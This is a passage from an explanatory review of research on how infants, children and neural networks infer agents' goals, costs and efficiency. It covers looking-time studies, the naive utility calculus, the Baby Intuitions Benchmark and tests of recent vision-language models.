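The first group's result rules out the idea that infants know only a simple rule, such as "agents go straight to their goals", since neither jump was straight. If infants simply liked high or fast jumps, the second group would have shown this too, since it saw the ball make exactly the same movements. But infants in the first group could still have learned during the experiment that this ball was efficient, or that its jumps matched the height of the barriers.

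The third group could not have learned either of these things. They had repeatedly seen the ball jump high over empty ground, yet they looked longer when it jumped higher than it needed to over the first barrier in its way. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants have a general expectation that agents act efficiently, and that they apply it again when an agent's circumstances change, even if the agent has never acted efficiently before.

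The second group's results are weaker evidence that infants expect nothing from an inefficient agent. With no barrier in the way, both jumps were unnecessary, so the infants never saw an efficient alternative. The contrast between the first two groups was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded one infant with an unusually large influence on the result.

Infants in the third group may still have taken the ball's history into account, expecting somewhat less efficiency from a ball that had jumped for no reason, as an observer who estimated a separate β for each agent would. The difference between their looking times was 2.3 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds in the first group. Liu and Spelke found no reliable difference between the two groups' reactions, but with only 20 infants per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Researchers have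 also tested infants' expectations of inefficient agents on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which the section on neural networks covers.

### When the movement is the goal

Infants who see pointless jumps might also think the agent enjoys jumping. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) studied this kind of explanation in adults. Participants watched a cartoon character called Tim jump, slide to one side and back, then jump and slide to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space.

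Everyone who saw the balls said Tim intended to sort them. Of those who saw the empty space, 50 said Tim intended only to make the movements, while 33 suggested an outside goal, such as reaching something high up. These answers matched what people predicted. Among those who had named only the movement as the goal, 36 of 43 expected Tim to keep alternating sides, compared with 2 of the 26 who had seen the balls.

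In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim through the same movements while he slept. None of the 30 viewers took the movements as Tim's goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw Tim move without the machine. People therefore take a movement as the goal only when it seems intentional and they can find no better reason for it.

Like the greedy planner in the previous section, the explanation that a movement is itself the goal can account for any behaviour. Schachner and Carey argue that Bayes' rule limits when observers infer such a goal, because there are so many possible movements that any particular one is unlikely to be the goal.

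Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent wants to reach a cone and a 50% chance that it wants to perform one of 100 equally likely movements for its own sake, one of which is a jump. An agent that wants the cone will jump 90% of the time if a wall is in the way, but only 0.1% of the time if the path is clear. If the agent jumps when there is a wall, the observer should be 99% sure that it wants the cone. If it jumps when there is no wall, the observer should be 91% sure that it wants to jump for its own sake.

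Schachner and Carey did not test infants, but their results suggest another way to interpret the studies of inefficient agents. If some infants thought the agent was jumping just to jump, they would expect more jumping, while others might expect it to go straight to the cone. On average, the infants would then look equally long at both events, and the researchers would find no expectation even though most of the infants had one.

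### Replications and other measures

Chuey and colleagues, who include Liu, repeated Liu and Spelke's first experiment over video calls with 27 infants at home. The infants looked for an average of 19.7 seconds at the unnecessarily high jump and 14.1 seconds at the low one, much as they had in the laboratory. Their average age was 10.4 months, so the study does not confirm that six-month-olds have this expectation. The researchers also showed every infant the same six introductory trials instead of waiting for each infant to habituate.

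Online studies do not always match laboratory ones. Chuey and colleagues cite another group's test of infants' knowledge of physics over video calls. Infants looked longer when objects seemed to defy gravity, but not when one solid object passed through another, as infants in earlier laboratory studies had done. The difference may have more to do with watching a small screen than with what infants know. It matters for research on efficiency because jumping over a barrier is efficient only if the agent cannot go through it.

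Imitation provides evidence that does not depend on looking times. Skerry and colleagues describe an experiment in which 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light by pressing it with her forehead. The infants tended to use their own foreheads if her hands had been free, as if she must have had a reason for not using them, but tended to press the light by hand if her hands had been occupied. Other psychologists argue instead that infants copy whichever movements they can most easily match to their own.

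## How children use effort and cost to judge what others want

The infants in the previous section expected an agent to reach its goal efficiently. The effort an agent accepts can also show how much it wants the goal. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people reason this way from infancy. On this theory, observers assume that an agent chooses the plan with the greatest utility U, which is the reward R of the outcome minus the cost C of the actions:

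U = R − C

In the naive utility calculus, an agent does nothing if every plan has a negative utility. Observers infer an agent's rewards and costs by inverse planning. Unlike Csibra and Gergely's teleological account, the theory also covers how agents choose goals and whether they find any goal worth the effort.

The theory describes how people think others choose, which may differ from how people actually choose. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare this way of thinking to everyday ideas about physics, which are too simple but work well enough for catching a ball.

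### What accepting or refusing a cost reveals

Suppose only one café is open, each step lowers the woman's utility by 1, and she always maximizes her utility. The observer initially thinks a coffee is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her.

| What she does | What the coffee is worth to her | Share of possibilities ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Walks two steps for it | More than 2 | 20% |
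| Walks six steps for it | More than 6 | 60% |
| Refuses to walk two steps | Less than 2 | 80% |
| Refuses to walk six steps | Less than 6 | 40% |

When someone walks to get coffee, the length of the walk sets a lower bound on how much she wants it, so a long walk is more informative than a short one. Refusing a walk sets an upper bound, so a refusal is more informative when the walk is short. Someone who quite likes coffee might refuse to walk six steps, but someone who won't walk two steps can hardly want it at all.

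If both cafés are open and she walks past the near one, the far one must be worth at least 4 more to her, because it takes four extra steps.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula to allow for errors, which makes these bounds less strict. With β = 1, a woman who values the coffee at 5 would still walk six steps for it 27% of the time.

The bounds also hold only if walking is a cost. If the woman enjoys the walk, her six steps reveal little about how much she wants the coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that people normally treat actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and that they consider other explanations only when this one fails. The adults who saw Tim jump around an empty space did something similar when they decided that he simply wanted to make those movements.

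### Barriers, ramps and gaps

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested 80 infants in three experiments. In the first, infants watched an animated circle approach a square and a triangle on separate occasions. Each time, a barrier fell in its way. The circle jumped over a low barrier to reach the square but backed away from a medium one. It jumped over the medium barrier to reach the triangle but backed away from a high one.

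If the three barriers take 2, 5 and 8 units of effort to jump, the square must be worth between 2 and 5 units to the circle, and the triangle between 5 and 8. The circle reached each target equally often, so an observer who only counted successful approaches would find no difference.

In the test, the circle stood on flat ground halfway between the two targets and went to one of them. The other experiments replaced the barriers with ramps or gaps. The table gives average looking times, with effect sizes in standard deviations.

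| Obstacle | Infants | Circle chose the target it had done less to reach | Circle chose the target it had done more to reach | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds | 0.50 |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds | 0.41 |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 0.40 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers had not predicted the direction of the first result, but they had predicted the other two.

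The later experiments tested simpler explanations. A jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster, so infants might have used distance or speed instead of effort. The ramps controlled for both, but infants might still have learned that agents climb higher for things they like. The jumps over gaps all reached the same height and took the same time, so the circle did not spend longer on one target than on the other. Liu and colleagues compared several computational models and found that only a model with general costs and rewards could explain these results and those of earlier infant studies.

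A simpler rule could still explain the results. Infants might expect an agent to prefer the target it crossed a bigger obstacle to reach, if steep ramps and wide gaps count as big obstacles. They did not have to subtract effort from reward in the test, because both targets were equally easy to reach. They only had to remember which target the circle had worked harder to reach.

### Choosing the better bargain

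If infants compute utilities, they should also expect an agent to take more of something it likes and to choose the easier of two equally good options. In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) found no clear evidence that ten-month-olds have either expectation.

In their first experiment, 24 infants saw an agent repeatedly choose a banana over a strawberry. The agent then chose between one banana and three. Infants looked for an average of 19.3 seconds when it took three bananas and 15.0 seconds when it took one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Yet infants of this age crawl towards the larger of two amounts of crackers when they choose for themselves.

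In the next experiment, the agent jumped over both a low wall and a high wall to get bananas. It then faced both walls at once, with a banana behind each. The infants looked only slightly longer when it jumped the high wall (29.9 seconds) than when it jumped the low one (27.1 seconds). One statistical test gave some support for the idea that infants expected the agent to take the easier route, but another did not. The researchers repeated the experiment without sound effects, which might have kept drawing infants back to the screen, and again concluded that infants did not expect the agent to take the easier route.

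One possible explanation is that infants identified the agent's goal without considering what else it could have chosen. Three bananas would then look to them like a new goal rather than a better version of the old one.

The evidence is stronger for older infants. Schingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal*, used eye tracking to test whether infants aged 14 to 16 months could predict which of two identical outcomes an agent would choose. The infants looked more often towards the one that cost less to reach, and the researchers found that this was not just because it was more eye-catching. The ability to compare costs may develop between the ages tested in the two studies, but the studies also used different measures.

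### Costs other than effort

A rule about effort cannot explain why someone would avoid a jump that is easy but dangerous. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the experiment with gaps, but varied their depth instead of their width. Every jump was physically identical and successful. Beforehand, the infants saw a ball fall into three trenches. It stayed intact in the shallow one, broke into five pieces in the medium one and shattered in the deep one.

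Thirty-two 13-month-olds saw an agent take a greater risk to reach one target than another. They looked longer when the agent later chose the target it had risked less to reach (24.6 seconds) than when it chose the other (21.5 seconds). In another experiment, 30 infants of the same age saw the agent choose between two identical targets, one across a shallow trench and one across a deep trench. They looked for 26.5 seconds when it jumped over the deep trench and 21.6 seconds when it jumped over the shallow one. When a star hovered over each trench instead, they looked longer at the shallow one, so an attraction to deep trenches doesn't explain the result.

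Infants might have learned to associate depth with damage from seeing the ball break. The researchers therefore tested another 42 infants, aged 12 to 15 months, over video calls, using a soft ball that squashed on landing and sprang back. These infants also looked longer when the agent jumped over the deep trench.

Ten-month-olds did not reliably infer what the agent preferred from the danger it accepted. They looked longer at the more dangerous choice in the laboratory but not over video calls. Most infants of this age have not begun to walk, so they may not yet have learned how bad a fall can be.

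There are two ways to add danger to the utility formula. An observer could subtract a penalty for jumping over a deep trench, just as for effort. Or the observer could consider what would happen if the agent fell. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the jump costs 2 and the agent falls one time in 20. If a fall costs 20 in the shallow trench and 100 in the deep one, the expected utilities are

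- Shallow: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 2 = 6.5
- Deep: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 2.5

The second method requires infants to imagine this agent falling, which they have never seen. The experiments cannot distinguish the two methods, since both predict that the agent will choose the shallow trench. A simple rule that deeper trenches are worse would also predict this choice.

### Two agents working together

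In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, Mascaro and Csibra (2022) tested whether infants can add up the costs of two agents' actions. In their animation, one agent carried a ball to a gap in a wall and pushed it through. A second agent picked it up on the other side and put it on a stack. Barriers forced the agents to make detours.

When two agents share a job, one can save itself a step by using a nearer gap but make its partner walk four more. Sixteen 14-month-olds saw two films in which each agent took the shortest route for its own part of the job. In one film, a different route would have made the combined distance shorter. The infants looked longer at that film, with a large effect size of 0.79, although the agents moved the same way in both. The infants must therefore have considered the two parts of the job together. But the researchers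 measured effort as distance, so a rule that favours the shortest total path would also explain the result. The researchers' study of younger infants was inconclusive.

In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) found that 14-month-olds do not always expect agents to choose the option that takes the least effort. In each of three studies, 24 infants watched two agents choose a route to some apples. Blocks obstructed both routes, and the agents had to push them aside either separately or together.

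| Harder route | Easier route | Looking time, harder route | Looking time, easier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, three pushes each | Separately, one push each | 10.3 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Together, three pushes each | Separately, one push each | 6.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Together, three pushes each | Together, two pushes each | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Infants expected the agents to take the easier route when both routes required them to work separately, but the harder route when only that one allowed them to work together. The difference in the third study was not statistically significant.

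The second result could be explained if infants think agents enjoy cooperating, but, like the greedy planner, this kind of explanation can fit almost any choice. The reward for cooperating would also be the same on both routes in the third study, so infants should still have expected the agents to choose the easier one. Infants may instead have used a simple rule that agents cooperate when they can. Or they may not have noticed the difference between two pushes and three, which was smaller than the one in the first study. The films also differed in the number and size of the blocks, which might have affected how long infants looked.

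### Learning from the options someone passes over

Children can infer preferences from choices even when they see no obvious difference in effort. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) explain several such findings with a model that economists use to study how people choose cars and refrigerators. The model treats an object's utility as the sum of its features' utilities and assumes that people choose according to the Boltzmann formula.

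In an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The children then chose which of three toys the squirrel liked. They did this twice, with different toys the second time. A child who guessed both times would average 0.67 choices of the toy the squirrel had taken.

| Share of red discs in the box | Chance that five random picks would all be red | Times children chose the squirrel's toy, out of 2 |
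|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.02% | 1.67 |

The squirrel did the same thing each time, but its choices were better evidence of a preference when red discs were rare. The model predicted this pattern closely. It also predicted that children would learn nothing from a box containing only red discs. Children who saw that box chose the red disc slightly more often than chance, but not reliably. Lucas and colleagues suggest the children may have realized that the squirrel could have left the discs in the box.

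Jara-Ettinger and colleagues interpret such results in terms of cost, because finding rare toys takes more time and attention. Lucas and colleagues' model fits the results without including cost, so the experiment does not show that children were thinking about effort.

The same model may explain how children learn that people have different tastes. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at eating raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. Most children preferred the crackers themselves. The 18-month-olds offered broccoli 69% of the time, but seven of the eight 14-month-olds in this comparison offered crackers.

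Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who considers two hypotheses, that everyone has the same tastes and that each person has their own. The shared-tastes hypothesis is simpler and explains a few observations well when a child's family mostly like the same things. As the child sees more choices, small but consistent differences between people make separate tastes more probable. A 14-month-old could therefore be reasoning sensibly from limited evidence. The simulation shows that this explanation could work, but the researchers did not measure how many choices real children had seen, and eight infants is a very small number.

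### Could not or did not want to

If an observer knows what someone wants, seeing them pass it up can reveal how hard it would be for them to get. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told five-year-olds about two puppets, one that liked crackers more than cookies and one that liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers.

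If the puppet that preferred crackers valued them 4 units more than cookies, climbing must have cost it at least 4 units more than reaching the low box. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so its choice was no evidence of whether it could. Neither puppet tried to climb, so the children could not have answered by comparing effort. They had to consider what each puppet wanted along with the fact that it didn't climb.

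Five-year-olds also account for costs when they infer preferences. They saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when the two were equally far away, but choose cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had taken each treat once, yet the children concluded that it preferred crackers. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that children understand both costs that are the same for everyone and costs that differ from person to person. A high shelf, for example, is harder for everyone to reach than a low one, but it is especially hard for someone who can't climb.

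Even two-year-olds seem to take ability into account when they judge a refusal. In one experiment, one puppet got a toy to play music on the first try, while another needed several attempts. The toddlers preferred the more competent puppet and judged it to be nicer. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers still wanted to play with the competent puppet, but now they thought the less competent one was nicer. Helping would have taken the competent puppet little effort, so its refusal was better evidence that it did not want to help.

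*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) describes a related preference with two possible explanations. Toddlers may think that someone climbing a steeper hill needs more help. Or they may infer that someone who tries to climb a steeper hill wants more strongly to reach the top, and so gains more from help.

Younger infants may not think about helping in this way. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports an experiment in which a helper could help another agent reach its goal in either of two ways, one of which saved the agent more effort. Twelve-month-olds did not appear to expect the helper to choose that way. They may have seen both actions as helping without comparing how much each helped.

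A poor choice can also come from ignorance. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed four-year-olds two puppets that each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One of them then said "yuck". When asked which puppet had never seen the fruits before, the children picked the one that said "yuck". They seemed to understand that this puppet had chosen based on the reward it expected, and that its expectation could be wrong.

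Adults who reason this way can still misjudge a refusal. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people may wrongly assume that helping is no harder for others than it would be for them, or forget that someone who wanted to help may have planned badly.

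## Neural networks that expect efficiency from inefficient agents

Psychologists can't control what an infant has seen before a study, so they can't easily tell which expectations the infant has learned. Researchers who train a neural network choose every example it learns from, so they can test whether it learns to predict agents from examples, without the built-in model of planning that IRL and inverse planning rely on.

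### Learning about agents from examples

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, describe a network called *ToMnet* that observes an agent in a few past episodes and then predicts what it will do in a new one. ToMnet has three parts:

- The *character net* turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total summarizes how this agent differs from others.
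- The *mental state net* summarizes what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The *prediction net* combines both summaries with the current scene to predict the agent's next action, or which object it will end up taking.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make its predictions about many agents more accurate. The training data don't include the agents' preferences. The weights are the same for every agent, so they come to act like a prior over agents in general, while the character summary acts like a posterior for one agent.

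In the first experiment, each agent ignored its surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent strongly favoured one action. In another, most agents mixed their actions. After an agent moves left once, the chance that its next move is also left is, by Bayes' rule, 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. A network trained on one population came close to the ideal predictions for that population but did worse on the other. A network trained on both learned to allow for both kinds of agent.

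Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that planned the best route to one of four objects in a maze. In one version, a fifth of the agents received 50 times the usual penalty for each step, so they generally took the nearest object. ToMnet could distinguish the two groups after observing a single episode. If an agent had gone to a distant object, the network predicted that it would choose the same object again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would take a nearby one next time. With other agents, ToMnet learned to predict the effects of false beliefs, such as an agent returning to where it last saw an object that had since moved.

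The agents in the maze tests were new to ToMnet but came from the same populations as its training agents, so these tests don't show how well it would predict a kind of agent absent from its training. The first experiment suggests that its predictions would get worse.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to test networks on situations that differ from their training. Its videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials followed by a test trial, which comes in an "expected" and an "unexpected" version.

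The training set contains 28,000 episodes of four simpler kinds. In one, an agent goes to the only object on the grid. In another, it keeps choosing the same one of two objects right beside it. All the training episodes end as expected, and none of the agents is inefficient.

Since a network can't look longer at a surprising event, the researchers measure its *prediction error*, the difference between what it predicted and what happened. They define the network's surprise as its largest error at any step of the test trial. The network gets a pair of trials right if its surprise is greater for the unexpected version, so guessing would score 50%.

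Three of the tests concern efficiency:

- In the *path control*, an agent walks around a barrier during familiarization. The researchers then remove or move the barrier, and the agent takes either an efficient path or its old path, which is now inefficient.
- The *time control* is similar, but both paths take equally long, so a network can't succeed by predicting that trials will be short.
- In the *irrational-agent test*, one agent walks around a barrier during familiarization, while another follows the same curved paths with no barrier in the way. Both then take an inefficient path in the test. The benchmark counts a network as correct if it is more surprised by the agent that used to be efficient.

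Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks based on ToMnet's design. Two predicted the agent's next move. The first averaged information from separate moments in the familiarization trials, and the second was a recurrent network, which reads events in order. The third network was also recurrent but predicted the next video frame. The table compares these networks with the hierarchical Bayesian model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built for the benchmark. The last column covers a test of whether each model predicts that the agent will go to its usual object after the two objects swap places.

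| Model | Path control | Time control | Irrational agent | Usual object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move prediction, averaging | 94.0% | 99.1% | 73.8% | 26.3% |
| Move prediction, recurrent | 92.8% | 99.1% | 56.5% | 48.3% |
| Video prediction, recurrent | 99.2% | 99.9% | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 94.9% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 99.7% |

The networks predicted efficient paths almost perfectly, but the two recurrent networks barely distinguished the agent that had acted efficiently from the one that had not. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the networks had "over-generalized" efficiency.

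A network can pass both controls by predicting that every agent will take the shortest path to an object, without learning anything about the individual agent. Such a network would make the same prediction for both agents in the irrational-agent test and score about 50%. The results in the last column also suggest that the recurrent networks made little use of familiarization. They tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was closer, even if the agent had chosen the other one eight times.

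Even the ability to predict efficient paths depended on how the scenes looked. When the researchers trained and tested the video network on 3D versions, its scores on the two controls fell to 66.3% and 75.4%.

### Why the training favours this mistake

The corridor example from the section on inferring goals and efficiency together shows how a lack of inefficient agents in training could produce these scores. Suppose an observer knows which end the agent is heading for and initially thinks β = 0.5 (careless) and β = 2 (careful) are equally likely. The agent then takes two wrong steps in a row.

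| Earlier steps | Probability of β = 2 before the wrong steps | Probability of β = 2 after them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten correct | 95% | 8% |
| Eight correct, two wrong | 4.5% | 0.02% |

The two wrong steps change the observer's belief about the first agent but only confirm its belief about the second. If we measure surprise by the change in this probability, the first agent surprises the observer much more, as the benchmark requires.

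Suppose the observer has only seen careful agents and is certain that β is 2. It will expect each step to be correct with 98% probability, even after watching an agent take hundreds of wrong ones. The same two wrong steps will surprise it equally whichever agent takes them.

A network trained on the benchmark is in much the same position. Its training agents don't differ in efficiency, so learning to detect efficiency during familiarization would not improve its predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiments with mixed populations suggest that a network would do better if some of its training agents were inefficient. The low scores are therefore better evidence about this training set than about what neural networks can learn.

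The hierarchical model scored 96.6% partly because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built in the assumption that agents differ in efficiency. But unlike the networks, it also received the exact positions of everything on the grid and had its plausibility judgements tuned on 220 artificial episodes similar to the benchmark's tests. The researchers made these episodes because the training set contains no implausible behaviour. The scores are therefore not a fair comparison between Bayesian and neural methods.

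### Later networks with the same training

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a transformer, a network that learns which parts of the earlier frames to use when predicting the next one. It scored 98% on tests where a previously efficient agent took either an efficient or an inefficient path, but only 34% on the irrational-agent test. A score below 50% means its prediction error was usually higher for the agent that had been inefficient all along.

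To find out why, Hein and Diepold compared the network's internal activity after efficient and inefficient familiarization. The early layers responded differently to the two agents, but the difference almost disappeared in the later layers, so the network's predictions for both agents were similar. Hein and Diepold think the error was slightly larger for the inefficient agent because the training data included no inefficient agents, which made the network's predictions less certain.

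In *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) combined a transformer with a graph network, which represents the agent and objects as points linked by their spatial relations. Their network, IRENE, scored 85.7% on the irrational-agent test. It also scored 74.9% at recognizing that a new agent may not share the old agent's preferences, and was the first neural network to do clearly better than chance on that test. But it scored only 48.5% at predicting that an agent would go to its usual object, compared with about 81% for Hein and Diepold's transformer.

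All five networks learned from the benchmark's training episodes, yet their scores on the irrational-agent test ranged from 34% to 86%. Training without inefficient agents makes over-generalizing likely, but it does not determine how a network will respond to one. IRENE's score shows that inefficient familiarization changed its predictions in a useful direction, even though it had no training examples from which to learn how inefficient agents behave.

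How researchers measure surprise can also affect the scores. The largest prediction error in a trial may be unrelated to the event meant to be surprising. In a different test, for example, Hein and Diepold's transformer usually predicted that a key would vanish at the first step, although the agent had not picked it up. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) addresses this problem in video models of physical events by measuring prediction error only where and when a violation is visible. The same method could show whether a network's surprise at an inefficient agent comes from the detour itself.

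### What 11-month-olds did

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 11-month-olds some of the benchmark's videos over video calls. In the main experiment, 58 infants took part in one or more of six tasks.

In one task, 47 infants saw an agent move efficiently around barriers. The barriers then changed, and the agent took an efficient path in one test trial and an inefficient path in the other. The infants looked longer at the inefficient path (p = .008). In another task, 49 infants first saw an agent make the same movements without any barriers in the way. In the test, their looking times for the two paths did not differ significantly (p = .119).

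When the researchers compared the tasks directly, they found no reliable difference between the infants' reactions to the efficient and the inefficient agent (p = .484). These two results therefore don't show that infants treat the agents differently, and the researchers concluded that infants expect both agents to act efficiently in a new environment.

That conclusion goes further than the data, because the experiment was not precise enough to tell whether infants' expectation of efficiency was the same for both agents, weaker for the inefficient agent, or absent for the inefficient agent. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the changed barriers may have led only some infants to expect efficiency again. Earlier evidence was also mixed. Gandhi and colleagues had relied partly on the control group for the jumping circle, which did not expect efficiency, but infants in Liu and Spelke's study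 did expect it from a previously inefficient ball.

Stojnić and colleagues also trained new versions of the three networks and tested them on the videos the infants had seen. They concluded that the networks did not expect a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion that networks over-generalize efficiency, even though the earlier paper's four authors all worked on this one too.

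### Two different comparisons

The two papers address different questions about the inefficient agent. The benchmark compares two agents that both take an inefficient path in the test, while the infant study compares an efficient and an inefficient path taken by the same agent. The table gives made-up prediction errors for three possible networks.

| Network | Efficient agent, efficient path | Efficient agent, inefficient path | Inefficient agent, efficient path | Inefficient agent, inefficient path |
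|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects efficiency from everyone | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Can't predict an inefficient agent | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learns how efficient each agent is | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The benchmark's irrational-agent test compares the two errors for inefficient paths. Both errors are 5 for the network that predicts efficient paths for every agent and for the one that cannot predict an inefficient agent's path, so each network would score about 50%. The benchmark cannot distinguish them because its test never includes the inefficient agent taking an efficient path.

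The infant study's comparison does distinguish them. A network that expects efficiency from everyone has errors of 1 and 5 for the inefficient agent's two paths, while one that can't predict this agent has errors of 5 and 5. The second pattern would explain both papers' findings about networks. On this reading, seeing an inefficient agent disrupts the network's predictions, and the resulting lack of any clear expectation looked like over-generalized efficiency.

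This explanation is plausible but not established. The networks in the two papers came from separate training runs, and networks that have never seen an inefficient agent may react to one differently from run to run. Over-generalization also remains a good explanation for Hein and Diepold's transformer, because its later layers represented the two agents so similarly.

Hein and Diepold argue that their transformer's below-chance score is closer to infants' intuitions, because infants also expected the inefficient agent to act efficiently. But the transformer's score is based on a comparison between two agents, not between two paths as in the infant looking-time results. The closest infant match to the benchmark's test is the direct comparison between tasks, which showed no reliable difference between the agents. If infants treat the two agents alike, they would fail the benchmark's irrational-agent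 test.

### Which answer should count as correct

If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model reasons like an infant, it is premature to define a correct answer for inefficient agents. The same is true of some of its other tasks. Infants showed no reliable expectation about a new agent's preferences, about an agent whose usual object had become inaccessible, or about an agent that fetched a key it no longer needed. The hierarchical model scored above 98% on all three. Such scores show that a model gives the answers the benchmark's designers chose, but not that it matches infants. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledged that no measure exists on which infants' performance counts as 100%.

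Comparing average reactions can also mislead. Stojnić and colleagues found that a hypothetical model that showed no surprise at anything came closer to the infants' averages than any of their three networks did. The infants' average reactions were small, so a network with the right expectations could still match them poorly if its expectations were much stronger.

The benchmark's answer is easier to defend if the aim is good inference. In the corridor, an observer who has seen ten correct steps gives the next step a 97% chance of being correct. After eight correct steps and two wrong ones, the observer gives it a 74% chance. The observer still expects the inefficient agent to act efficiently, but less strongly, and so is more surprised when the efficient agent takes a detour. This pattern, shown in the last row of the table of errors, would pass the irrational-agent test and also fit the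 claim that infants expect efficiency from both agents.

This argument assumes that an agent's detours reveal a lasting tendency to be inefficient. The benchmark's inefficient agent follows paths that would be efficient if there were a barrier, rather than wandering at random. An observer might suspect an invisible barrier, as infants do when an agent jumps for no visible reason. If there were one, the agent would be perfectly efficient, and its detour in a new environment should be as surprising as any other agent's. Another observer might think that the agent likes curved paths and expect more of them. Familiarization alone can't determine which explanation is right, so what an observer should expect depends on how likely they thought each one was beforehand.

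A better version of the test would measure each of the four errors in the table separately. Researchers could then see whether a model expects efficiency from an inefficient agent, and whether it expects less efficiency from that agent than from an efficient one, without deciding in advance which answer is correct.

### Other benchmarks and newer models

*AGENT* (2021), a benchmark by Tianmin Shu and colleagues, uses 3D animations to test whether models expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. The researchers checked it against adults' judgements, whereas the Baby Intuitions Benchmark relied on earlier infant studies. AGENT's tests also resemble its training data more closely, which probably explains why networks that imitate actions did better on it. But it doesn't compare efficient agents with inefficient ones, so a model that expected every agent to be efficient could still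 do well.

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and Dillon, 2024) extended this kind of testing to social relationships and beliefs. Neural networks again had difficulty attributing goals.

All these studies used small networks that learned mainly from the benchmarks' own videos. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) instead tested eight large vision-language models without any special training. The paper includes results from models released as recently as early 2026.

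Their test resembles Woodward's. In 100 videos, a person or animal moved to one of two objects, and the objects then swapped places. In another 100, a swinging pendulum pushed an inanimate thing, such as a ball, towards one of the objects before the swap. The models had to choose which of two pictures came next. For comparison, 200 adults each watched one video. The table shows how often each model and the adults predicted movement to the same place as before, rather than to the same object.

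| Observer | Person or animal | Inanimate thing |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 25% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 15% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 94% |

All four models in the table made the distinction in the right direction. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that people and animals would return to the same place, but much less often than it did for inanimate things. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made almost no distinction or made it in the wrong direction. The older failures to attribute goals are therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do. The test did not include inefficient agents, so it does not show whether these models would expect efficiency from them.

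Treger and Ullman also studied how networks learn this distinction. They trained two versions of a network to predict where an actor would go. One received a label marking the actor as animate or inanimate, but had to learn what the label implied. With 320 training examples, it predicted every test case correctly, while the version without labels reached about 80%. They then retrained both versions on examples with new actors whose earlier choice was visible. The labelled version again reached 100%, while the other reached about 65%.

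The label identified which difference between actors mattered. The hierarchical Bayesian model had similar help because it assumed that each agent has its own β, so it only had to estimate the value. Agents never differ in efficiency in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's training examples, so a network trained on them would have to learn that agents can differ in this way without seeing an example of it.

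## How rational language models take people to be

The networks in the previous section learned only from efficient agents. Large language models learn from text in which people make many kinds of mistakes, so they could have learned how irrational people can be. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested whether five models from 2024 had learned this.

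### Predicting which gamble people will choose

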